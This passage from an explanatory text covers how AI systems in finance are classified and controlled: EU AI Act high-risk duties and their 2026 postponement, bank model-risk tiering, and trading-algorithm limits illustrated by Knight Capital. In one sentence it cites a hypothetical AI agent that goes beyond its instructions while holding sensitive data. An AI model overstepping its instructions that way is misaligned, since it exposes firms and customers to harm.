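| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Information | Supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limits | Tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them |

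Before launch, the provider must also check that the system meets the requirements and register it. For credit, insurance and employment systems, the provider does this check without an outside assessor. Applicants have a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

A lender that holds no data on its applicants' ethnicity will struggle to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened an existing permission to use sensitive data of this kind. Deployers, and providers of systems outside the high-risk category, may now use such data too when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

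#### Human oversight under Article 14

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system.

For credit scoring, the Article requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a person to approve every decision. Human-on-the-loop monitoring may therefore be enough for a lender that processes thousands of small loans. Such a lender could comply without anyone looking at most applicants' files, although EU data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

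#### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, as well as which groups it may affect and how it could harm them. They also set out the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify the supervising authority of the result.

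This duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems. It does not apply to most private employers. A lender must therefore assess its credit model, while a delivery platform generally need not assess the system that deactivates its couriers. Both systems are high-risk, and losing the job may hurt a courier more than being refused a loan hurts an applicant.

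The omnibus makes the assessment easier to prepare. Deployers may refer to or reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment they have already written, and the Commission's AI Office must provide a template questionnaire. However, a data protection assessment may contain little about, for example, what happens to a family that cannot get a mortgage.

### How banks can use their existing rules

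EU law already requires banks to have internal controls, clear responsibilities and risk management, and the AI Act lets them meet some of its duties by following those rules. A bank that provides a high-risk system can satisfy most of the requirement for a quality management system this way, but it must still meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. A bank that deploys a high-risk system can meet its duty to monitor it by following its financial governance rules. Banks may keep the logs and technical documentation with their other regulatory records, and their financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act too.

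None of this exempts the credit model from the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, since financial rules mainly protect the bank's soundness.

Whether a bank's capital model is high-risk depends on what the bank uses it for. Banks use these statistical models to calculate how much capital they need to cover possible loan losses, and the recitals exclude models used for this purpose from the high-risk category. But if a bank uses the same system to decide who gets a loan, the European Commission counts it as high-risk. If the bank runs two separate systems, only the credit-scoring system is high-risk, even if it uses the capital model's output as an input. Supervisors and banks will have to decide case by case where the boundary between systems lies.

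### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through the omnibus, which it adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems listed in Annex III, including credit, insurance and employment |
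| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

According to the legislators, the delay happened because technical standards were late and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The standards matter because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

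Private firms may not have to comply until long after the new date. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A vendor that sells the first copy of a credit model in November 2027 can still sell it in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Lenders therefore have a reason to launch early and to put off major improvements to old models. Lenders often refit their models to new data, so the strength of this incentive depends on what counts as a significant change. For credit models that also serve as capital models, the European Commission points to the existing definition of a material change in banking law.

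The guidelines are late too. Article 6 required them by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the consultation was extended to 23 July and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be legally binding, but a firm that departs from them should expect to justify its reading to the authorities.

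Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only delay what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. The omnibus reduced some paperwork, for example by shortening the registration of exempted systems and allowing small and mid-sized firms to use simpler technical documentation. But it did not change the list of high-risk uses in credit, insurance and employment. Lenders will therefore face much the same demands in December 2027 as those set out in the 2024 Act, and sellers whom the list originally left out are still outside it.

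### Similar lists elsewhere

Colorado passed the first broad US state law of this kind in 2024. The original act covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. It included car and home insurance, which the EU leaves out. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the act with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law still covers a list of consequential decisions, but relies more on notice, reasons for adverse decisions and human review than on the original act's general duty to prevent discrimination.

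California's privacy regulator took a similar approach in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which came into effect on 1 January 2026. The rules cover "significant decisions" about financial or lending services, housing, education, health care, and employment or independent contracting, including pay. Firms must notify people before using the technology, provide information about the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Firms that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties.

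Two features make California's list narrower than it looks. The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A firm can therefore avoid them by involving a person who understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Involving such a person does not take a system out of the EU's high-risk category. California's underlying privacy law also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which excludes much of the data used in ordinary bank lending.

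South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its "high-impact" category includes AI systems used in energy, health care and transport, and in evaluations that significantly affect people's rights, such as hiring and loan screening. Operators of these systems must manage risks, keep records, provide human supervision and explain results as far as technically possible. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. An unsure firm can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact, whereas an EU provider has to decide for itself and defend its decision later.

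All these lists cover consumer lending, but none names securities trading or product ranking. They focus on decisions about an identifiable person, which makes them easier to apply but leaves out harm that spreads through a market.

### How well does classification by list work?

The main advantage of a list is supposed to be that firms can predict how their systems will be classified. The appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, tested this in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) by applying the draft AI Act to 106 systems used in various parts of companies. It found 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, compared with the 5% to 15% the Commission had expected.

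In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) applied the Commission's original 2021 proposal to AI products and projects in a German database. Only about 30% would have faced any regulation under the Act. They also often found it unclear whether a provision applied, and they warned that the database was not representative.

These studies are better evidence of ambiguity in the early drafts than of how many systems will be high-risk today. Neither sample was random, and neither focused on electronic markets. Legislators later rewrote parts of the high-risk list, added the exemption for minor tasks and required the Commission to publish worked examples. The examples address some of the criticism by showing lenders that the list excludes margin credit but includes a combined scoring and pricing system. But the exemption creates new uncertainty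 because firms must judge whether a task is narrow or merely preparatory. Repeating the appliedAI study under the final guidelines would show whether the share of unclear cases has fallen.

Clearer wording would not fix the EU list's omissions. Four of the five market applications are easy to classify under the list, but three of those four fall outside it. Defenders of the list can reply that it was never meant to cover every harm, and that trading and marketplaces have their own laws. This is a good reply where those laws impose suitable controls, but "not high-risk" then means only that one set of duties does not apply. A firm that takes it to mean the system is safe may give a large trading algorithm less attention than a model for small consumer loans.

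The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new act of Parliament, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as uses already listed. Car insurance might qualify as an essential private service. Securities trading fits none of the areas, so adding it would almost certainly require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

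## How do financial firms and their supervisors tier AI systems?

Banks also rate the systems that the EU's high-risk list leaves out, such as fraud models and trading algorithms. Long before machine learning became common, large banks sorted their statistical models into tiers and tested the top tier hardest. They now treat AI systems in much the same way. A supervisor, such as a central bank, checks whether the bank's ratings and controls make sense.

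### From inventory to tier

A hypothetical bank uses one model to score applicants for personal loans and another to sort incoming letters and forms into folders. The steps below draw on the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft guidance, which describes the assessment but leaves each firm to design its own tiers.

The bank starts with an *inventory*, a record of each system's purpose, data, supplier, limitations and responsible staff, along with any uses the bank prohibits. Some large banks keep theirs in dedicated software that also tracks approvals and shows which models depend on one another. Others with fewer AI systems use a spreadsheet. Both can miss systems, because employees may use AI tools without permission and suppliers may add AI to a product the bank already has. Some banks therefore check suppliers' release notes for new AI features.

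The next rating is *materiality*, which depends on how critical the business line is and how much that line relies on the system. If personal loans make up 40% of the bank's lending and the model decides most applications, the model's materiality is high. The sorter works for the same department, but its materiality is low because staff could file the post by hand for a week.

The *inherent-risk* rating covers the harm a system could do to the bank or its customers before the bank applies any controls. The assessor considers how complex and autonomous the system is, what data and other systems it can access, how much staff rely on its output, and whether people could realistically oversee it. The credit model rates high because it can refuse thousands of people and may discriminate in ways that are hard to spot. The sorter rates low if it can only place documents in folders and staff would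 soon notice a missing form.

The bank then combines the two ratings into a *tier*. One simple method is to use the higher rating, with tier 1 getting the most attention:

| | Low inherent risk | Medium inherent risk | High inherent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low materiality | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium materiality | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| High materiality | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |

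Using the higher rating puts the credit model in tier 1 and the sorter in tier 3. Averaging the ratings would put an unimportant but dangerous system in the middle, where it might get only routine checks. The drawback of using the higher rating is that tier 1 can fill up. If a bank has 300 systems in tier 1 and ten people to test them, the tier does little to help them decide which systems to test first.

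The business unit that wants a system may propose the system's ratings. Under the usual "three lines of defence", a separate risk team then challenges those ratings, and auditors check that the whole process works. Without this challenge, the people who most want to launch a system would also decide how much scrutiny it gets.

The tier determines the controls. For the credit model, the bank could copy a retail lender that the Financial Stability Board uses as an example. The lender's new model had hundreds of variables and predicted somewhat better than the old one, but staff could not fully explain it. Consumer-law specialists reviewed the inputs and outputs, and the lender dropped variables closely correlated with characteristics it may not use. It also set a higher performance standard than usual and planned to monitor the new model frequently and run the old one alongside it for comparison.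 The sorter needs much less, perhaps a test on a sample of documents before launch and a monthly count of errors.

The bank next estimates the *residual risk* that remains with these controls in place. Suppose the sorter handles 5,000 documents a day and misfiles 2% of them, or 100. If staff catch 90 of those, 10 stay misfiled. The bank can probably accept losing 10 duplicate payslips, but not 10 letters from borrowers who can no longer pay. Residual risk is harder to estimate for the credit model, since the bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay.

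It is safer for a bank to set a system's tier by inherent risk and use residual risk to decide whether the system can launch. If residual risk sets the tier, a well-controlled system gets a lower one, and if that tier requires fewer controls, the bank may remove the safeguards that justified it. Canada's questionnaire for government departments combines the two kinds of risk, since good safeguards can reduce the score that determines a system's level.

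Finally, the bank *reassesses* each system regularly and after certain events, such as an incident, a drop in performance or a decision to use it more widely. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often try AI in less critical work and extend it as they gain confidence. A tier can therefore become too low even if the software hasn't changed. If the bank began using its sorter to find hardship letters and pass them to a support team, an error could leave a borrower without help when they needed it. Ratings can also fall, for example when an unfamiliar technique becomes well understood.

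### Why materiality and risk need separate ratings

Materiality is a system's importance to the firm, and risk is the harm the system could do. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of an AI agent that performs a minor task but has access to a large amount of sensitive data. The firm could easily manage without the agent, but the agent could do serious damage if it went beyond its instructions. A bank that rated its systems only by materiality would put this agent in the lowest tier.

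Customers can lose out in the same way. Suppose the bank also makes small loans to 2,000 people on low incomes, and that these loans make up 0.1% of its lending. The model that scores these applicants hardly matters to the bank by lending volume, but a wrong refusal may harm them more than it would a wealthier customer. The Board's approach partly deals with this by counting legal duties towards customers as part of materiality and harm to customers as part of risk. Its definition of risk does not mention harm to anyone other than the firm and its customers, so a firm could follow it closely and still overlook how its trading algorithm might harm the wider market.

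One of the Board's case studies, on a large regional bank, shows how risk can change while materiality stays much the same. The bank's models alert staff to small businesses whose cash flow is getting worse. In 2022 they identified more than 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. Staff contacted the businesses early and could offer new repayment terms, and more than 80% of the borrowers flagged as at risk avoided default. The case study does not report how many healthy businesses the models flagged, or how many borrowers would have recovered without help.

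As long as an alert leads only to a conversation, a false alarm does little harm. If the bank cut a business's credit line after each alert, a false alarm could push a sound company into trouble. That second use would deserve a higher inherent-risk rating, even though the models and the loans they cover would be the same.

### The 12 sound practices

The Financial Stability Board treats this assessment as one of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms. It published the final version on 15 October 2026. The first four practices concern the whole organisation and the other eight concern individual systems, from their design to their retirement. As DIGIT summarises them, they are:

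| Practice | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Match AI use to the firm's strategy and the risk it is willing to take, with senior leaders overseeing it |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Decide who is responsible for what |
| 3. AI risk management | Add AI to the existing risk framework and keep records of each use |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Keep skills, rules and controls up to date as the technology changes |
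| 5. Risk assessment | Assess each use's significance and risk before launch and afterwards |
| 6. Technology selection | Choose systems that suit the business need and the risk |
| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete, reliable and secure |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Understand how systems reach results, and add controls where this is difficult |
| 9. Performance management | Test systems and keep monitoring them |
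| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to risk, complexity and autonomy |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Prepare for threats that involve AI, and share information about them |
| 12. Third-party risk management | Manage dependence on outside suppliers |

The fifth practice largely determines how much effort the firm puts into the later ones. A system the firm rates high on importance and risk should get more testing, closer monitoring and stronger human oversight than one it rates low on both.

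The Board applies proportionality to firms as well as to systems. It expects more from firms that are large, complex or closely connected to others, and from any firm that uses AI in critical functions. A small firm can adapt the practices or apply only the relevant ones. These two principles conflict when a small lender relies on one model for every loan, and the Board gives no rule for choosing between them. The model's importance should probably count for more than the lender's size, because a wrong refusal does the applicant the same harm whether the lender is small or large.

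Following the practices can also lead a firm not to use AI. In another case study in the Financial Stability Board's draft, a large international bank developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing non-AI model. It did not consistently do so in tests, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Firms supplied the case studies to illustrate good practice, so the case studies can't show how often a bank in the same position launches its model anyway.

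The final text goes further than the draft on AI agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the Board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. DIGIT reports that the Board also added material on documentation, transparency and suppliers. Orrick (2026), a law firm, notes that the Board did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, although some of them would help.

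### Can voluntary guidance stay voluntary?

The practices are not binding, but in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects them to influence how supervisors work. An examiner judging a bank's AI controls may well use them because they are an authoritative list that is readily available.

In its consultation response, the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and securities firms, broadly supported the practices but warned supervisors against turning them, or the case studies, into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). It asked the Board to present the draft's references to dedicated inventory software, detailed documentation and particular cybersecurity frameworks clearly as examples. Otherwise, a bank that keeps an accurate inventory in a spreadsheet could fail an inspection, while a bank with an incomplete inventory in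 dedicated software could pass.

GFMA also wanted lighter treatment for low-risk systems and for tools that only help staff with internal work. It argued that automated alerts and independent tests can oversee such systems better than manual reviews that add nothing. It suggested that business units could test and monitor low-risk systems without involving the separate risk team. It objected to any assumption that a process becomes riskier just because AI supports or replaces it.

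The last objection is reasonable, since the process that AI replaces may have been full of mistakes. But leaving out the risk team works only if the tier is right. A business unit that underestimates the risk of its own system would also avoid the check most likely to catch the error. A bank could keep most of the savings by having the risk team re-rate a random sample of low-tier systems each year.

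GFMA's members have an interest in flexible requirements because they would bear the cost of stricter ones. Their complaint that banks often can't get enough information from AI providers to assess a system, and may lack the bargaining power to demand it, is harder to dismiss. In such cases, the Financial Stability Board advises doing more testing, starting with low-risk uses, or considering not using the product. But the 2026 UK survey showed that many firms already depend on suppliers for their most important systems.

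### The US guidance of April 2026

US regulators have dealt with the worry about prescriptive rules by stating in their guidance that banks need not follow it. The Federal Reserve issued this guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, jointly with the two other main federal bank regulators. It replaced SR 11-7, which had guided US banks since 2011. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also suit smaller banks with many complex models.

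Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio, for example. Assessing purpose takes judgement. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does not, so a model can be material even if its portfolio is small.

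A bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which here means risk from properties of the model itself, such as its assumptions, complexity and data quality. The Financial Stability Board's guidance uses the term more broadly. A simple model can still be risky if it is highly material or if someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

More material models need more thorough testing before launch, more rigorous validation (an expert check that the model works and that its limits are clear), and closer monitoring afterwards. A bank may only need to list the models it considers immaterial, watch their performance, and look out for changes that would make them material. Whoever challenges a model should have the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed.

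Supervisors do not criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, so a bank can choose its own method. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. However, a supervisor who sees a weak tiering system may find it hard to demand changes before something goes wrong.

SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. SR 11-7 covered adverse consequences more broadly, including damage to a bank's reputation. Under the new wording, a model that wrongly refuses good borrowers matters mainly because the bank loses business. US fair-lending law separately prohibits discrimination, but a tier based only on SR 26-2 may understate the harm to applicants.

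The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as new and rapidly changing. They can reasonably argue that detailed guidance on agents would soon be out of date, and they tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for these systems. If a bank uses a conventional machine-learning model to score an applicant and a large language model to write the summary that a loan officer reads, both can influence the decision, but the guidance covers only the scoring model. Because the exclusion depends on the technique rather than the harm, a bank that tiers only what SR 26-2 covers could leave some of its most autonomous systems without a tier.

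### How other supervisors set the tier

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks for safety and soundness, set out its expectations in a statement called SS1/23. Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, OSFI, has a guideline called E-23. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI risk guidelines in November 2025. All three ask firms to vary their controls with a rating, but they build the rating from different ingredients:

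| Document | Firms it is aimed at | Main factors in the rating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Exposure and purpose, together with the model's inherent risk | Non-binding, issued April 2026 |
| UK SS1/23 | Banks and similar firms with approval to calculate capital using their own models | Materiality and complexity | Supervisory expectation since May 2024 |
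| Canada E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Size and importance, along with complexity, autonomy and effect on customers | Applies from May 2027 |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | All financial institutions that MAS regulates | Impact, complexity and reliance on the AI | Published for consultation in November 2025 |

Reliance is a particularly useful factor for AI decision systems because it distinguishes a score that a loan officer weighs against other evidence from the same score used to refuse the loan automatically. The German Data Ethics Commission drew a similar distinction. SR 26-2 partly covers reliance under exposure, but a bank that measures exposure only by portfolio size would give both uses the same rating.

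Under the UK statement SS1/23, an AI model counts as more complex if it is hard to explain or could be biased. A model that is hard to explain can therefore be placed in a higher tier even if it covers few loans. Firms are also expected to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, so the supervisor knows whom to question. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live expectation "with enforcement bite", in contrast to the American approach.

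An international bank may have to put the same model in different tiers in London, New York and Singapore. GFMA complains that such differences add cost and can create conflicting duties, and that even basic definitions vary. One solution is for the bank to keep a single inventory that rates each model separately for size, complexity, reliance and effect on customers. It could then calculate the tier each supervisor expects without reassessing the model.

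In May 2026, IOSCO, the body of securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervisors themselves. It also announced plans to examine how capital markets firms govern, disclose and keep records about their AI systems. This could help fill a gap, because most of these tiering documents come from banking, where supervisors mainly worry about a firm's losses. Securities regulators also have to protect investors and keep markets orderly.

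### What supervisors found inside firms

Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, examined 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice for its 2024 report *Beware the gap*. The firms reported 624 uses of AI that they had launched or were developing in December 2023. Only 12 had AI policies that mentioned fairness or related ideas, and 10 had policies on telling affected consumers about AI. Some firms assessed risk from the viewpoint of the business instead of the consumer, and ASIC found gaps in how firms assessed risks such as algorithmic bias.

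These figures describe a small group of firms three years ago, and firms have written many more policies since. But new policies may not change the viewpoint from which firms rate their systems. A firm that considers only how a failure would harm the business will give a low rating to any system whose mistakes mainly harm customers.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and published its observations that December. Most of the banks rated their AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they relied on it, and MAS later used the same three factors in its proposed guidelines. The banks' earlier use of these factors is evidence that the approach is practical, but it doesn't show that their ratings were accurate.

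MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) engaged with about 140 firms during 2025. The FCA found that firms struggle to judge whether their suppliers' AI activities fit their own risk frameworks. A firm with a sensible tiering method may still assign the wrong tier because it lacks facts about the supplier's AI.

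In October 2026 the FCA followed this with *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision, industry contact and AI testing programmes. The FCA has long said that it will not write AI-specific rules, and firms had found it hard to work out how the existing ones apply. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three main subjects: the duty to consumers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and expects closer supervision. The attention to vulnerable customers is important for tiering because a rating based on loan volume or revenue would miss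 them.

### Do firms under-rate their own systems?

Firms have an incentive to under-rate their AI systems, since a lower tier means less testing and a faster launch. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16% as high. These figures don't show whether firms under-rated their systems, because most AI in a bank may in fact do minor work such as searching documents.

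ASIC's finding is better evidence, because it describes a way of rating that would systematically miss harm to consumers. But none of these reviews had independent assessors re-rate a sample of systems and count how often they disagreed with the firm. Comparing tiers across banks is not enough either, because, as the Federal Reserve points out, similar models can present different risks at different banks.

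Stronger evidence comes from credit risk, where researchers could compare banks' ratings with what happened later. EU rules let banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied loans in Germany and found that banks using this approach systematically under-reported risk. Banks with more to gain under-reported it more.

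Banks probably have less incentive to under-rate AI systems than to underestimate loan risk, but also less chance of being caught. Lower capital requirements save a bank a great deal of money, while a lower AI tier may save a few weeks of testing. But loans eventually default or get repaid, so researchers can discover when an estimate was too low. No similar event shows that an AI system belonged in tier 1 instead of tier 2.

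### The withdrawn SEC rule

A more basic problem is that a system can work exactly as the firm wants and still harm the customer. To address this, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule in July 2023 that would have required brokers and investment advisers to examine the technology they used to interact with investors, including AI, for conflicts of interest. If a system put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect rather than just disclose it.

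Supporters of the rule argued that software can learn what prompts each customer to trade and can influence millions of people at once. They doubted that disclosure would help, because few investors could understand how a complex model was steering them or would read a warning at every interaction. A firm's internal tiers offer customers little protection against this, because a model that raises revenue as intended does not look like a failure to the firm.

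Critics, including the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, objected that its definition of technology was so broad that it could include spreadsheets and simple financial calculators. Firms would have had to review and document many harmless tools. The critics also said that existing law already required advisers and brokers to act in their clients' interests, and that treating technology more strictly than human advice would discourage useful innovation.

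The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The objection about breadth was strong, but a tiered version could have answered it by exempting simple tools and focusing on systems that adapt to individual investors. The claim that existing law was sufficient is more doubtful. The main conduct rule for US brokers applies when they recommend a trade or an investment strategy to a retail customer, and a trading app whose model learns when a notification will get someone to trade may never make a recommendation.

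## How are trading algorithms controlled when nobody can review each order?

The EU's high-risk list leaves out trading algorithms, but securities regulators have applied detailed rules to them for more than a decade. Most of these rules were written with ordinary software in mind. They cover systems that act before anyone can review their orders, and they require people to decide in advance what to test, how much an algorithm may trade and when it must stop.

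### Why a person cannot approve each order

Suppose an algorithm sends 2,000 orders a second. If a reviewer needed five seconds per order, the firm would need 10,000 reviewers working without a break, and prices would have moved by the time they approved an order.

The firm could instead ask one person to watch the algorithm and stop it if it goes wrong. If that person takes ten seconds to react, the algorithm sends

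2,000 × £5,000 × 10 = £100 million

of faulty orders first. An automatic limit of £2 million stops it after 400 orders, or 0.2 seconds. The firm's loss depends on what it costs to reverse the trades. At 7% of their value, roughly the rate in the Knight Capital case below, the firm would lose £7 million with the human monitor and £140,000 with the limit.

If an algorithm normally trades at this pace, a limit on the total value of its orders would stop it just as quickly when it is working correctly. Firms therefore also limit quantities that should stay small in normal operation, such as the net position in each share (purchases minus sales). Someone still has to choose each limit, and as with a bank's fraud threshold, tightening it catches more errors but also interrupts more legitimate business.

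Some firms have a trader authorise orders before they are sent. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, still treats this as algorithmic trading because a computer has chosen the price, size or timing. The trader's authorisation therefore does not exempt a system from the EU rules, whereas human involvement can exempt one from California's rules on automated decisions. The EU rules do not cover an algorithm that only identifies a trading opportunity, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade.

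### The controls that take the place of review

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details, and the UK has kept its own version. The US counterpart is the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one, whether or not they use algorithms.

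All the RTS 6 articles below spell out duties under Article 17(1) of MiFID II:

| Control | What the firm does | RTS 6 | Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests the algorithm away from the live market, then launches it within narrow limits | Articles 5 to 8 | No specific test, but a general duty to manage risk under (b) |
| Pre-trade limits | Blocks orders automatically when their price, value, volume or number is out of bounds | Article 15 | (c)(1), including credit and capital thresholds |
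| Real-time monitoring | Watches for disorderly trading and acts on alerts | Article 16 | (c)(2)(iv), immediate trade reports to surveillance staff |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders at once | Article 12 | Not named, but the general duty under (b) applies |
| Record-keeping | Records changes to the software, who approved them, and all trades | Articles 5(7) and 17(3) | (b), a written description of controls and procedures |
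| Annual self-assessment | Checks its systems and its compliance, and stress-tests them | Articles 9 and 10 | (e)(1), a yearly review |
| Named responsible person | Has a designated person authorise each launch or major update | Article 5(2) | (e)(2), yearly certification by the chief executive |

*Testing* must show that the algorithm behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. No test environment fully reproduces how other traders respond to the algorithm, so RTS 6 also requires a controlled launch, with caps on the number of securities, orders and trading venues and on position sizes.

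*Pre-trade limits* can be soft or hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it. A hard block stops the order, and ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if the trading desk can override it on its own. RTS 6 lets a firm send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

Limits also have to cover both the original order and the pieces an algorithm splits it into. An algorithm might send an order for 100,000 shares in slices of 100. If it fails to detect that the order is complete, it can keep sending slices indefinitely without breaking a limit on any one of them. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total.

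The trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to that trader both *monitor* the algorithm. Alerts must appear within five seconds. In the example above, the algorithm would have sent £50 million of orders in that time, so monitoring cannot replace the limits. Monitoring is more useful for catching trading that stays within every limit but still looks wrong.

The *kill function* has a similar weakness, since it cancels only unfilled orders and leaves completed trades in place. To stop one faulty algorithm without stopping the rest, the firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order.

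For the self-assessment, the risk team writes a report that goes to internal audit, if the firm has one, and then to senior management for approval. The stress tests use twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

A firm that buys its algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA says the contract should let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A broker that lets clients trade under its name must pass their orders through limits that the broker controls. An outsider trying to find out who is responsible for an order can therefore always start with the firm that sent it to the exchange.

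The core duties have changed little. ESMA reviewed pre-trade controls after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, and wrote its 2026 briefing after that review. Most firms had the controls, but ESMA found that their practices often diverged and were "not always robust". In the US, PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) describes a notice that would continue the existing paperwork without adding duties. In a later notice, summarised in PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC estimates the burden at about 160 hours a year for each of 500 broker-dealers.

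### Knight Capital, 2012

Neither of the two best-documented failures of these controls involved machine learning. The first started with old code on a server at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. This account follows the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

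Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a Knight technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg afterward. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

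On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and triggered the old function. It kept sending orders to the market because it received no signal that the customer orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or around 1,500 a second. By the end, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

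Knight's staff had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

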